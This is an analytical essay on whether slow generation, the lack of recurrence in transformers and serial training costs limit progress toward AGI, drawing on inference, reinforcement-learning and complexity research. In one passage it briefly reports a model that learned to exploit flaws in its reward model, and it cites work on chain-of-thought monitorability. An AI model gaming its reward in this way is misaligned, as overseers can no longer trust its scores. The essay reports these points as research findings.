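Speculative decoding reduces the number of sequential steps. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one, and the small model continues from there. The large model may therefore produce several tokens each time it reads its weights, which speeds up generation even for a single user. Gschwind reports that speed-ups of at least two times are common. A variant called LayerSkip, in which the model's own early layers write the draft, achieves speed-ups of 1.34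 to 2.16 times. Epoch AI estimates that the best systems triple the speed of generation, but that total output rises only by a factor of 1.6 to 2 because the method doesn't speed up prompt reading.

Copies that start from the same text can also share part of their caches, which Cannell mentioned as an active area of research. In *Tokasaurus*, Juravsky, Chakravarthy and colleagues describe software they built to detect these shared beginnings and read them once for the whole group. With this and other improvements, the software produced up to slightly more than three times as much text as standard programs in tests of total output. Sharing is especially useful in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at the same problem.

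Finally, providers can match hardware better to prompt processing (prefill) and text generation. In chunked prefill, a chip uses its idle arithmetic units to process some users' prompts while it generates text for others. Providers can also use one group of machines to process the prompts and send the finished caches over a network to another group that generates the replies. Stratechery argues that GPUs are wasteful for both jobs because their expensive memory sits idle during prefill and their arithmetic units sit idle during generation. NVIDIA now offers racks of Groq chips for inference alongside its Rubin GPUs.

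### How large the gap is now

Epoch AI calculated the combined effect of these methods for Kimi K2.6, assuming a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips, prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000. For a single user, the rack would need about 1 millisecond to read the prompt and 870 milliseconds to write the reply. Each generated token would therefore take about 7,000 times as long as each prompt token.

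If 870 users share the rack, each uses about 1 millisecond of its time for reading and 1.5 milliseconds for writing. That reduces the gap to a factor of 12, and speculative decoding could reduce it to about 4, close to the ratio in the price lists. Real chips do somewhat worse. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and estimated that the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their memory bandwidth. This would roughly double the gap to about 9, still within the commenter's range of 3 to 10.

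Premise 2 is therefore right about the direction of the difference, but for a provider with many users, the cost gap is closer to tenfold than a thousandfold. The speed gap is harder to close. In this example, the rack could read a prompt at 8 million tokens per second, but even a lone user would receive only about 1,150 new tokens per second without speculative decoding.

Long histories also still slow text generation. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 chips and their GB300 successors installed by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Prompts 16 times as long would reduce the output 40-fold, partly because the chips would also spend more time processing them.

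An AGI might need a much longer history than that. Patel suggested that a model learning a job only from the text in front of it would need about 100 million tokens to match an employee with a month's experience there. At Kimi K2.6's rate, the cache for that many tokens would take up 3.5 TB, seven times as much as the weights. Cannell's figure of 1 TB per copy was far too high for the chatbots of 2024, but it may not be for the kind of AI he had in mind. Pope thought sparse attention could help, but he noted that the maximum length of text had stayed at around 100,000 to 200,000 tokens for a year or two, which he blamed on memory bandwidth.

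## Whether slow generation limits learning from experience

Slow generation can hold back AGI only if a model needs experience that existing text doesn't provide. Cannell thought models did need such experience, and wrote that large training runs were the only way for these models to learn anything lasting. He thought the brain trained itself in a similar way but in much shorter cycles, by replaying recent events during sleep.

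Cannell wrote this in 2023, when companies trained language models mostly on text written by people. Models now also learn from their own attempts at tasks, so it is possible to check whether slow generation gives them too little experience.

### How attempts become training data

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, explains the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a model that had already learned from ordinary text and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards success instead of supplying examples to copy. The questions had answers that a program could check, such as maths problems with a known solution. Each question went through four steps:

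1. The model writes 16 separate attempts, called rollouts, one token at a time.
2. A program scores each attempt.
3. The training software compares each score with the scores of the other attempts at the same question.
4. The software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

For the comparison in step 3, DeepSeek uses

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 attempts. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the question.

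Only the first step has to run token by token. The finished attempts are ordinary text, so the software can process all their tokens at once in step 4.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, without showing it any human-written worked solutions at this stage. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. The training took 198 hours on 512 NVIDIA H800 chips and would have cost about $202,000 at rental prices. In each round, the model wrote 8,192 attempts, which the software divided into 16 batches, one for each weight update. The 10,400 updates therefore took 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. If a round corresponds to a night's sleep in Cannell's comparison, the training fit almost 80 nights into each day.

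### What the waiting costs

Generating the attempts still takes most of the training time. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) measured three training jobs and found that generation took 63% to 87% of each round. The highest figure was for Moonshot's Kimi K2, where weight updates took 10%. *RollVerify* (2026) gives a typical range of 70% to 80%, and *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 50% to 80%.

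These shares limit the benefit of faster generation. Eliminating rollout time entirely would only double the number of rounds if rollouts take half of each round, and would allow about 7.7 times as many if they take 87%. But companies might prefer to use faster generation for longer attempts, so the benefit could be greater than these figures.

Much of the delay comes from a few very long attempts. In *TAILROLL*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) ran one training job on four copies of a model. The median attempt took 5 seconds, but in one round the longest took 94 seconds, and copies that had finished their work sat idle until it was done. Across their tests, the copies were idle for 17% to 57% of the rollout time. Even a scheduler that knew the length of every attempt in advance hardly helped, as its total time was within 0.2% of the ordinary scheduler's.

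Gholipour and colleagues explain this with a simple lower bound:

$$T \geq \max\left(\frac{W}{N},\ L\right)$$

Here $T$ is the time a round takes, $W$ is the total work, $N$ is the number of copies and $L$ is the time the longest attempt takes. Adding copies reduces $W/N$ but does not change $L$. In all their workloads, $L$ was larger than $W/N$.

One solution is to stop the longest attempts early. Hu and colleagues object that the longest attempts are often the most valuable because they contain the most intricate reasoning. Gholipour and colleagues nevertheless stopped long attempts once enough other attempts at the same question had finished, and the model earned similar or higher rewards after 300 updates. That is a short run compared with DeepSeek's 10,400 updates, so the harm from losing long attempts might appear only later.

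In asynchronous training, the software updates the weights as soon as enough attempts have finished, while the longer ones continue. Hu and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan keep older versions of the model running so that each attempt can finish with the weights it started with. This made training up to 2.12 times as fast overall in tests on public benchmarks. In production, on thousands of chips, it made the rollout stage up to 6.2 times as fast.

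The disadvantage is that a model then learns partly from attempts by older versions of itself. According to *DARTS* (2026), this can make training unstable and the resulting model worse. Short attempts also finish first and can dominate the early updates. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it limits how outdated the data can be and sometimes discards short attempts that finish early. It now uses asynchronous training for nearly all its reinforcement learning, so it evidently considers the problems manageable.

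### How many updates fit in a month

Suppose each round has to wait for an attempt of 100,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, the attempt takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. At 1,000 tokens per second, it takes 100 seconds. The table shows how many rounds would fit into 30 days if the weight updates took no time.

| Longest attempt | Time at 50 tokens/s | Rounds | Time at 1,000 tokens/s | Rounds |
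|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 33 minutes | 1,296 | 100 seconds | 25,920 |
| 1 million tokens | 5.6 hours | 130 | 17 minutes | 2,592 |
| 10 million tokens | 56 hours | 13 | 2.8 hours | 259 |

Suppose that scoring and updating add 500 seconds to each round of 100,000-token attempts. At 50 tokens per second, rollouts would then take 80% of the time, in line with the published figures. The model would complete 1,037 rounds in a month, compared with 4,320 at 1,000 tokens per second, so a 20-fold increase in speed would yield only about four times as many rounds. With 16 updates per round, the slower model would receive about 16,600 updates in a month and the faster one 69,000. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took only 10,400, so 50 tokens per second is fast enough for training of that kind.

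It becomes a serious limit for attempts of millions of tokens. DeepSeek found that allowing attempts of up to a million tokens improved its newer model's results on very long tasks, so companies have a reason to want them. (Part of an agent's text comes from the tools it uses, and the model can read that much faster than it writes. On the other hand, it has to wait while the tools run.)

Asynchronous training allows more updates than the table suggests, because the software can learn from other attempts while a long one is still running. But it doesn't shorten the delay between taking an action and learning from it. If a program can score an attempt only at the end, a mistake in the first minute of a 56-hour attempt cannot affect the weights until the attempt ends.

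### Many copies or one long line

Slow generation limits total experience much less than it limits the length of a single unbroken line of experience. If $N$ copies each generate $v$ tokens per second for $t$ seconds, then

$$\text{total experience} = N \times v \times t, \qquad \text{longest line} = v \times t$$

More chips increase $N$, but only faster generation or more time can lengthen the line.

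Cannell estimates that a person thinks 10 billion tokens in a lifetime. A single copy of a model generating 50 tokens per second, five times as fast as he believes people think, would need more than six years to produce that many. Ten thousand copies would need less than six hours. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million attempts in eight days, which is about a lifetime's worth of tokens if they averaged 2,000 each. A person needs far fewer attempts to become good at competition maths, so the model learned less from each one, but it could make up for this because thousands of copies practised at once.

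OpenAI took this approach much further in September 2026, when it used AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at the same time and found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. They generated about 130 billion tokens, or 13 of Cannell's lifetimes.

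If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 13 million tokens at an average of 41 per second. A single agent working at that speed would have needed 100 years to write as much as all 10,000 did. OpenAI executives told reporters that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at its public prices for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

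The problem suited a large team because the agents could try many approaches at once, and a failed approach wasted only tokens. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages, about three per agent per hour. OpenAI also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. A smaller team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.

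However, the example is better evidence about solving problems than about learning. The agents shared their findings through text, and OpenAI doesn't report that their work changed the model's weights while they searched. OpenAI switched them to a better version of the model partway through, but that version came from a separate training run already under way. Each line of work was also fairly long. At Cannell's 10 tokens per second, a person would need 45 eight-hour days to think through 13 million tokens.

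### Tasks that do not divide

Some work has to happen in order. An engineer may have to see how one design fails before working on the next, and adding more engineers does not remove that wait. The lower bound from Gholipour and colleagues applies here too, with $L$ as the longest chain of dependent steps.

DeepSeek compared single agents with teams of agents on long programming tasks. On the FrontierSWE v2 benchmark, a team scored 13.5% after one hour, while a single agent scored 10.5%. After 20 hours, the team scored 32.9%. The single agent scored 28.2%, more than twice the team's score after one hour. On another benchmark, ProgramBench, the team's lead grew from less than one percentage point after one hour to almost ten after eight. More agents helped on both benchmarks, but they were a poor substitute for more time. DeepSeek describes the results as preliminary, and they compare only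 the best setups it found. A longer deadline also lets an agent generate more tokens in total, so the results don't isolate the value of one long sequence of steps.

Learning can be even harder to divide among copies of a model than problem-solving. Ten thousand copies that each spend one day in a job gather 27 years of experience in total, but all of it is experience of the first day. They also start with the same weights, so none can build on what the others learn until the weights are next updated.

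Companies have found partial ways to combine what separate copies learn. DeepSeek runs reinforcement learning several times with different settings, merges the resulting models and starts the next run from the merged model. It reports that this improves performance further. In the last stage of training, it teaches a single model to imitate more than 40 others trained on different subjects. These methods combine separate skills, but they don't show that many short periods of experience can replace a long one, such as the months an employee might spend seeing how early decisions turned out.

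Faster chips would often do little to shorten such periods. Anyone running a clinical trial has to wait for the patients, and anyone managing a project has to wait for other people. A model doing this work would face the same delays as a human worker, and generating text at 50 tokens per second is unlikely to be the slowest part.

### How far reinforcement learning answers the premise

Reinforcement learning has largely rebutted premise 2 for tasks that a program can check and a model can attempt within a few hours. Generation is still the slowest and often the most expensive step, but it provides enough experience for large improvements. DeepSeek runs millions of sandboxes (isolated computing environments where its agents can practise) at once, and its newer model's scores kept rising with more training updates.

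A shortage of good tasks may now limit learning more than slow generation does. DeepSeek attributes essentially all the gains from this stage of training to larger, more varied and more easily checked tasks and data. But it was comparing these with new training algorithms rather than with faster generation, which would also have let it complete more updates in the same time.

Premise 2 still matters for tasks that take days. If OpenAI trained a model on 88-hour attempts, it could run only eight in sequence each month. It could run thousands in parallel, but the model could still learn from completed attempts only eight times. Whether AGI needs this kind of training depends partly on how well skills transfer from shorter tasks to longer ones, and on whether a model can keep learning after deployment.

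Many other tasks lack a reliable score. For general requests, DeepSeek scored answers for helpfulness with a second model. In one experiment, these scores kept rising while the trained model got worse at competitive programming, because it had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring model. DeepSeek therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1. Faster generation would have given the model more practice without making the scores more reliable.

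## What recurrence is and what transformers lack without it

Premise 3 is that transformers lack the recurrence of brains. A language model has a feedback loop, since each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. But an ordinary transformer has no loop inside the network that would let later layers pass their results back to earlier ones without writing them out as tokens. How serious this is depends on how well feeding tokens back in can replace an internal loop.

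### Kinds of recurrence

A classic recurrent network has recurrence over tokens. After 500 tokens it has updated its state 500 times, and each update can build on all the earlier ones. The state usually has a fixed size, so the network may have to discard old information to make room for new.

In looping, also called recurrent depth, the model passes each token through the same layers several times before moving on. A model that runs 100 layers twice takes 200 steps per pass without needing more weights. If the number of loops is fixed, the number of steps per pass doesn't grow with the length of the text.

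In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps as tokens, which then become part of its input. This feedback is the only way an ordinary transformer's last layer can influence its first.

A transformer keeps its KV cache from one token to the next, much as a recurrent network keeps its state, but it only adds to the cache and never revises it. Take the sentence "The old man the boats", in which "man" is a verb. The model stores its keys and values for "man" before it has seen "the boats", so they probably reflect the more common reading, an old man. It has to correct the mistake while processing later tokens. However, the cache preserves far more detail than a fixed-size state, so the model can look up a name from 50,000 tokens earlier.

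Brains have something like each of these. They carry their activity forward from moment to moment, as a recurrent network carries its state. Signals also travel in both directions between brain areas. In the visual system, areas that respond to simple features such as edges send signals to areas that recognise objects, which send signals back. Neuroscientists distinguish a fast first sweep through these areas from the recurrent processing that follows, which seems to help with harder images, such as partly hidden objects. This later processing resembles looping, because the same neurons work on the same image again. People also talk to themselves and take notes, much as a model writes a chain of thought. Human memory is long-lasting but much less exact than a KV cache.

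The brain's first sweep through an image is quite shallow. Recorded brain activity differs between photos with and without an animal after about 150 milliseconds. At roughly 100 steps per second, that allows only about 15 steps in a row. The brain therefore needs recurrence mainly for thoughts that take longer than a glance.

### How far one pass can go

Let $h_t^{(n)}$ be the list of numbers that represents token $t$ after layer $n$. In an ordinary transformer,

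$$h_t^{(n+1)} = F_{n+1}\left(h_1^{(n)}, h_2^{(n)}, \dots, h_t^{(n)}\right)$$

where $F_{n+1}$ is the calculation in layer $n+1$. Each layer can use the previous layer's results for the current token and every earlier one. It cannot use the results of any later layer, even for tokens the model processed long ago.

Suppose a model with 100 layers is reading a detective story. At token 500, layer 60 works out that the butler lied about where he was. When the model reads token 501, layers 61 to 100 can use this conclusion, but layers 1 to 60 cannot. If it takes another 30 layers to work out who must have had the key, that result appears at layer 90. Only ten layers remain for anything that follows from it, however long the story is, because reading more text doesn't add layers.

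The model may also need to learn the same thing twice. Suppose layer 40 holds a fact about locks that would help with the second inference. That inference begins at layer 61, so it cannot use the fact unless training stores another copy in a later layer. A looped model could use the original copy on its second pass through the layers.

If the model writes "The butler lied", all 100 layers can use that conclusion. Each token it writes adds another pass through the layers, which is 100 more steps. The table compares the model with a brain that takes 100 steps per second.

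| Process | Steps in a row |
|---|---|
| Brain, one second | 100 |
| 100-layer model, one pass | 100 |
| The same model with its layers run twice | 200 |
| Brain, one minute | 6,000 |
| 100-layer model, 10,000 written tokens | 1,000,000 |

At 50 tokens per second, a model writes 10,000 tokens in 200 seconds. It takes about a million sequential steps in that time, 50 times as many as the brain's 20,000. The comparison is rough because a neuron's step is to add up its inputs and either fire or not, while a layer searches the whole text and then transforms what it finds. But a lack of sequential steps cannot explain the difference between a person and a model that reasons in writing. In a single pass, the model has about as many steps as a person has in one second.

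### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Computer scientists have a theory of which problems need long chains of steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies it to machine learning using threshold circuits, which are networks of simple gates whose inputs and outputs are ones and zeros. An AND gate outputs a one only if all its inputs are ones, while a majority gate outputs a one if more than half of them are. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates between the input and the answer.

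A problem belongs to the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length. The number of gates may grow with the input length $n$, but no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$. Merrill, Sabharwal and others have proved that, in a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

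Many useful problems are in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Working out a bank balance is one, because the order of the deposits and withdrawals doesn't affect the total. Keeping track of swaps is harder. Given a row of five cups of different colours and a list of 1,000 instructions such as "swap the first and the fourth", the task is to give the final order of the colours. A recurrent network can keep the current order as its state and update it 1,000 times. Each update is easy because there are only 120 possible orders.

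A transformer that reads the whole list at once can use a shortcut. It combines the first two swaps into a single reshuffle, the next two into another, and so on, which leaves 500 reshuffles. It then combines those in pairs, and after ten rounds only one is left. In general, this takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds for $n$ swaps. A theorem from the 1980s by David Barrington implies that no fixed number of rounds is enough for lists of every length, unless two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different are in fact the same. (With four cups or fewer, a fixed number would do.)

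In theory, then, any given transformer fails at some length, but that length could be enormous. If each round took two layers, a 100-layer model could manage 50 rounds, enough for about $10^{15}$ swaps, far more than any prompt could hold. Training may not find this method, and a model that hasn't learned it will fail much sooner. That failure would not show that the model had too few layers.

Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. Liu and colleagues use the example of Rule 110, which starts with a row of ones and zeros and produces new rows one after another. Each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Eight rules cover all the combinations, yet a large enough pattern can carry out any calculation a computer can.

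A wide network can skip some rows of Rule 110. A cell depends on $2k+1$ cells $k$ rows up, so a table for jumping ten rows needs $2^{21}$ entries, or about two million, which a large model could hold. A table for jumping 50 rows needs $2^{101}$, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$, which no computer could hold. Extra width can therefore replace a little depth, but the table grows exponentially with the number of rows jumped.

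| Problem | Steps in a row for $n$ items | For $n = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance after $n$ payments | A fixed number | The same as for any other $n$ |
| Order of five cups after $n$ swaps | About $\log_2 n$ | 10 |
| Row $n$ of Rule 110 | Roughly $n$, as far as anyone knows | Roughly 1,000 |

Liu and colleagues call a problem "inherently serial" if the number of steps must grow faster than any power of $\log n$ when the circuit's size stays within a power of $n$. By this definition, Rule 110 is serial and the cups are not. Nearly all experts believe that a computer can solve some inherently serial problems in a reasonable time, but nobody has proved it.

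### How writing removes the limit

The proofs about $\mathsf{TC}^0$ apply only to a single pass. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer that can write enough intermediate steps can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Li and colleagues proved a similar result the same year. The model can do this by imitating a circuit one gate at a time. For each gate, it looks up the inputs in the text, works out the result and writes it down for later gates to use. A circuit with 10,000 gates takes about 10,000 written steps, however deep it is.

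Liu and colleagues list chain of thought, recurrent networks and repeated layers among the methods that can solve serial problems. Chain of thought has an advantage over a recurrent network of fixed size. To follow a row of 1,000 cells in Rule 110, the network's state must hold at least 1,000 bits, and a long enough row will not fit in any fixed state. A transformer can write each row into its text, so its memory grows with the problem, up to the maximum length of text it can handle.

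A model can also carry a state without gaining serial depth. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, carries a state from token to token, but its update rule is simple enough for a chip to calculate all the updates in parallel. This makes training fast but limits a single pass to solving problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Liu and colleagues prove a similar limit for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many rounds. If the network that removes the noise is limited to $\mathsf{TC}^0$, running it for more rounds does not get the model beyond that class.

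These theorems establish only that suitable weights exist. A model still has to learn which steps to write, and the theorems don't establish how much training that takes. The success of reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming is better evidence that models can learn to do it.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that for many important problems beyond puzzles like Rule 110, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting how physical systems change, progress requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. They illustrate this with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so adding solvers would not finish it much sooner. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but only the easy ones divide well among processors.

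Their example from physics is a set of particles that move and collide. Billiard balls that bounce off walls and one another can be arranged to act as a computer. A program that could predict the outcome of any arrangement without following the collisions could therefore skip the steps of any calculation.

Liu and colleagues also apply the idea to video. If a model knows where every object is and how fast it is moving, predicting the next frame takes little computation. But if a ball rolls behind a sofa and the model loses track of it, the model has to go back to the last frame that showed the ball and replay everything since to work out where it should reappear. They suggest that this may be why video generators often break the laws of physics, since training on next-frame prediction does little to encourage tracking of hidden objects. A recurrent state would be a natural place to store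 the ball's position.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of the hypothesis. First, a problem counts as serial if its hardest cases are, even if a parallel method can solve most cases that come up in practice. The billiard-ball argument, for example, depends on balls arranged to form a computer, which the balls in an ordinary game are not. Second, an approximate answer may be good enough and need far fewer steps, as when forecasters predict the weather without tracking every molecule of air.

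Both limitations weaken the case for premise 3, because people don't solve the hardest cases exactly either. Nobody can work out row 1,000 of Rule 110 in their head. They would use paper, which is the human equivalent of chain of thought, or a computer, which a language model can also use. The hypothesis explains why models need long chains of steps for some work, but it gives no reason to prefer internal steps to written ones. It better supports the complaint about hardware. Liu and colleagues recommend investing in processors that run sequential steps faster, which would help with both internal and written steps.

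### What one token can carry

The strongest objection to the written loop is that it is narrow. A model with a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens chooses one of them at each step. The most information this choice can carry is

$$\log_2 130{,}000 \approx 17 \text{ bits}$$

An internal vector in a large model may contain 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 160,000 bits, which is more than 9,000 times the 17 bits a token can carry. Some of those bits are surely redundant, so the useful difference is smaller. But a token also usually carries less than 17 bits, because grammar and context make many tokens easy to predict.

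The 17 bits limit only what the last layer can send back to the first. The rest of the model's work on earlier tokens is still in the KV cache, where each layer can read the results of the layer below. A short note such as "try the second method" can be enough because most layers can still read the details of the method.

The narrow channel slows a model more when the model has to track a larger state. Five cups can be arranged in 120 orders, which need only 7 bits, so a single token could hold the order if the vocabulary had a symbol for each one. With one token for each colour, it takes five. A simulation of 1,000 moving particles has to track three numbers for each particle's position and three for its momentum. At 16 bits per number, the state takes up 96,000 bits. Writing it out would take at least 5,600 tokens, or almost two minutes at 50 tokens per second, for every step of the simulation.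 It would be better for the model to write a short program and run it.

Some thoughts can't be expressed in a few words or a program. A person reading the detective story might have a vague suspicion of several characters that shifts with each page. A model could keep part of this suspicion in its cache and write down the rest, but choosing words forces it to make the suspicion more definite. Writing things down can also help, because small errors in an internal state can build up over thousands of updates, while a written "7" is still exactly a 7 when the model reads it back. The model can also check its written steps and correct them.

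### What current models solve without writing

Researchers can measure how much a model does in a single pass by making it answer immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) describes such a test from September 2026. The testers told GPT-6 Astra not to plan or check anything and to give its answer as the first token of its reply. They used 31 sets of questions with one-token answers and six with longer answers. The model complied almost perfectly and produced no reasoning tokens.

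| Test | Correct without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 100% |
| Questions about cause and effect | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder pattern puzzles) | 55% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| Crosswords | 24% |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic) | 15% |

The results fit the theory fairly well. Ten lookups, each starting from the previous answer, are few compared with the layers of a large model. Sudoku and KenKen can require longer chains, and a solver may have to try a number and then undo it. Depth may not be the only reason for a low score, though. Crosswords depend on individual letters, which models process only indirectly because their input is split into tokens.

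The testers summarized the results by estimating a time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They think Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute arrived at a similar figure, 30 minutes, using only mathematics.

This number is very uncertain. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, which left too few hard questions to show where it starts to fail. A direct calculation from the one-token questions gave 2.5 hours. The testers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that take people from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When a commenter questioned this assumption, the testers replied that a model that cannot write anything down would very likely fail such long tasks, and that other reasonable assumptions gave medians between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours.

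The average also covers large differences between tasks. Among the sets that allowed a separate estimate, the horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a test of spotting sabotage from an agent's actions, and the middle values were only two or three minutes. At an 80% success rate, Astra's horizon was shorter still, at about a minute and a half, and people are often expected to succeed more than 80% of the time at work.

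Even so, these scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that thinking requires a brain's recurrence. In 20 minutes, a brain can take 120,000 steps in a row, far more than Astra takes in a single pass. According to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese article on the model's design, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra would take at most 200 steps per pass. It seems that much of what people do in a long series of steps can also be done by recalling the right knowledge and combining it in parallel.

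One experiment supports this explanation. The testers added meaningless filler, a list of numbers counting up from 1, to the end of each question. The filler contains no useful information, and it adds no layers because the model reads the whole prompt in a single pass, but it does give the model more token positions at which to work in parallel. With 500 filler numbers, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points, so more room for parallel work was enough to solve some problems that seemed to need more steps. The effect was smaller on most other tests, and filler lowered the score on one test of strategic reasoning.

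### Why single-pass reasoning improved

*Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) discusses reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, so it may not be an ordinary transformer. If the reports are correct, part of its performance may be evidence that recurrence is useful, even with no more than twice GPT-4's depth. Looping would let the model use a result from its later layers to look up facts stored in its earlier ones.

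But better training on ordinary text also improves single-pass reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2026) reports that lower perplexity and some architecture changes make models better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that a model's perplexity before fine-tuning correlates strongly with its later ability to reason without a chain of thought.

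*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. It concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason before they answer. Perplexity then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

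The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured perplexity produced this pattern. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this explanation but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. If the pattern is real, OpenAI's models became much more capable from 2023 to 2025 while the network that predicts each token hardly improved at predicting text. Much of the gain came from training it to use more passes, as one would expect if written steps can substitute for internal ones.

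### A limit in principle and a limit in cost

If the standard assumptions are correct, no amount of training could make a fixed stack of layers solve every case of a serial problem in a single pass. This limit would matter for AGI if models had to answer everything immediately, but they can write out intermediate steps first, and people also need time for difficult questions. When people have to react in a fifth of a second, their brains have time for only about 20 steps, fewer than a large transformer takes in one pass.

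If a model can write down its intermediate results, the lack of internal recurrence mainly slows it down. Writing out the order of the five cups after each of 1,000 swaps takes about 5,000 tokens, while a recurrent network needs only 1,000 updates. If the two networks are the same size, an update takes about as long as writing a token, so the recurrent network would finish about five times faster. The advantage would be larger for states that take many words to describe and smaller for steps that fit into a token or two.

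This overhead is closely related to premise 2, because chain of thought replaces recurrence by generating more text, which GPUs do slowly. Faster generation would reduce the time written reasoning takes, even if the transformer's design stayed the same. A better design could save the same time by doing more computation between written tokens.

Having to write out reasoning as text could still keep AGI out of reach if some essential kind of thinking took thousands of written tokens for every internal step. Nobody has shown that any kind of thinking does. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof by writing text and sharing it with one another, which is evidence that long, original mathematical reasoning doesn't take that many.

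## Why recurrent models are slow to train on parallel chips

A written chain of thought is a clumsy substitute for an internal loop, but training software can process the finished text all at once. According to premise 4, a recurrent model loses this advantage. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, made the same objection to the recurrent networks of its day, saying that recurrence "precludes parallelization within training examples" (quoted in Gonzalez, 2026, *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*).

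### Backpropagation through time

A recurrent network computes each state from the previous one, so when it trains on a text of 8,192 tokens, it must read the text in 8,192 consecutive steps.

The software then has to find out how to adjust the weights. It starts at the last token and works backwards, asking at each step how a small change in the state would have affected all the later predictions. This method is called backpropagation through time. For a state that is a single number, the rule is

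$$g_{t-1} = J_t\, g_t + e_{t-1}$$

where $g_t$ is the effect of a small change in state $t$ on the total error, $J_t$ is how strongly state $t$ responds to state $t-1$, and $e_{t-1}$ is the effect on the prediction the network makes directly from state $t-1$. Each $g$ needs the one after it, so the backward pass is another chain of 8,192 steps. Each backward step usually takes about twice as much work as a forward step.

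The repeated multiplication by $J$ also makes learning difficult. On its way from the last token to the first, a signal shrinks by a factor of about $10^{36}$ if $J$ is always 0.99 and grows by a factor of about $10^{35}$ if $J$ is always 1.01. Engineers keep the signal within bounds by adding gates, which let a network preserve parts of its state unchanged, and by capping signals that grow too large.

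### How long a large training run would take

Separate texts don't depend on one another, so the chips can process many of them in parallel. The texts used for one update of the weights are called a batch. The software averages the corrections computed from all the texts in the batch. Beyond some batch size, the average is already so accurate that adding texts barely improves it and just uses more data per update. This limits how many texts are worth processing in parallel.

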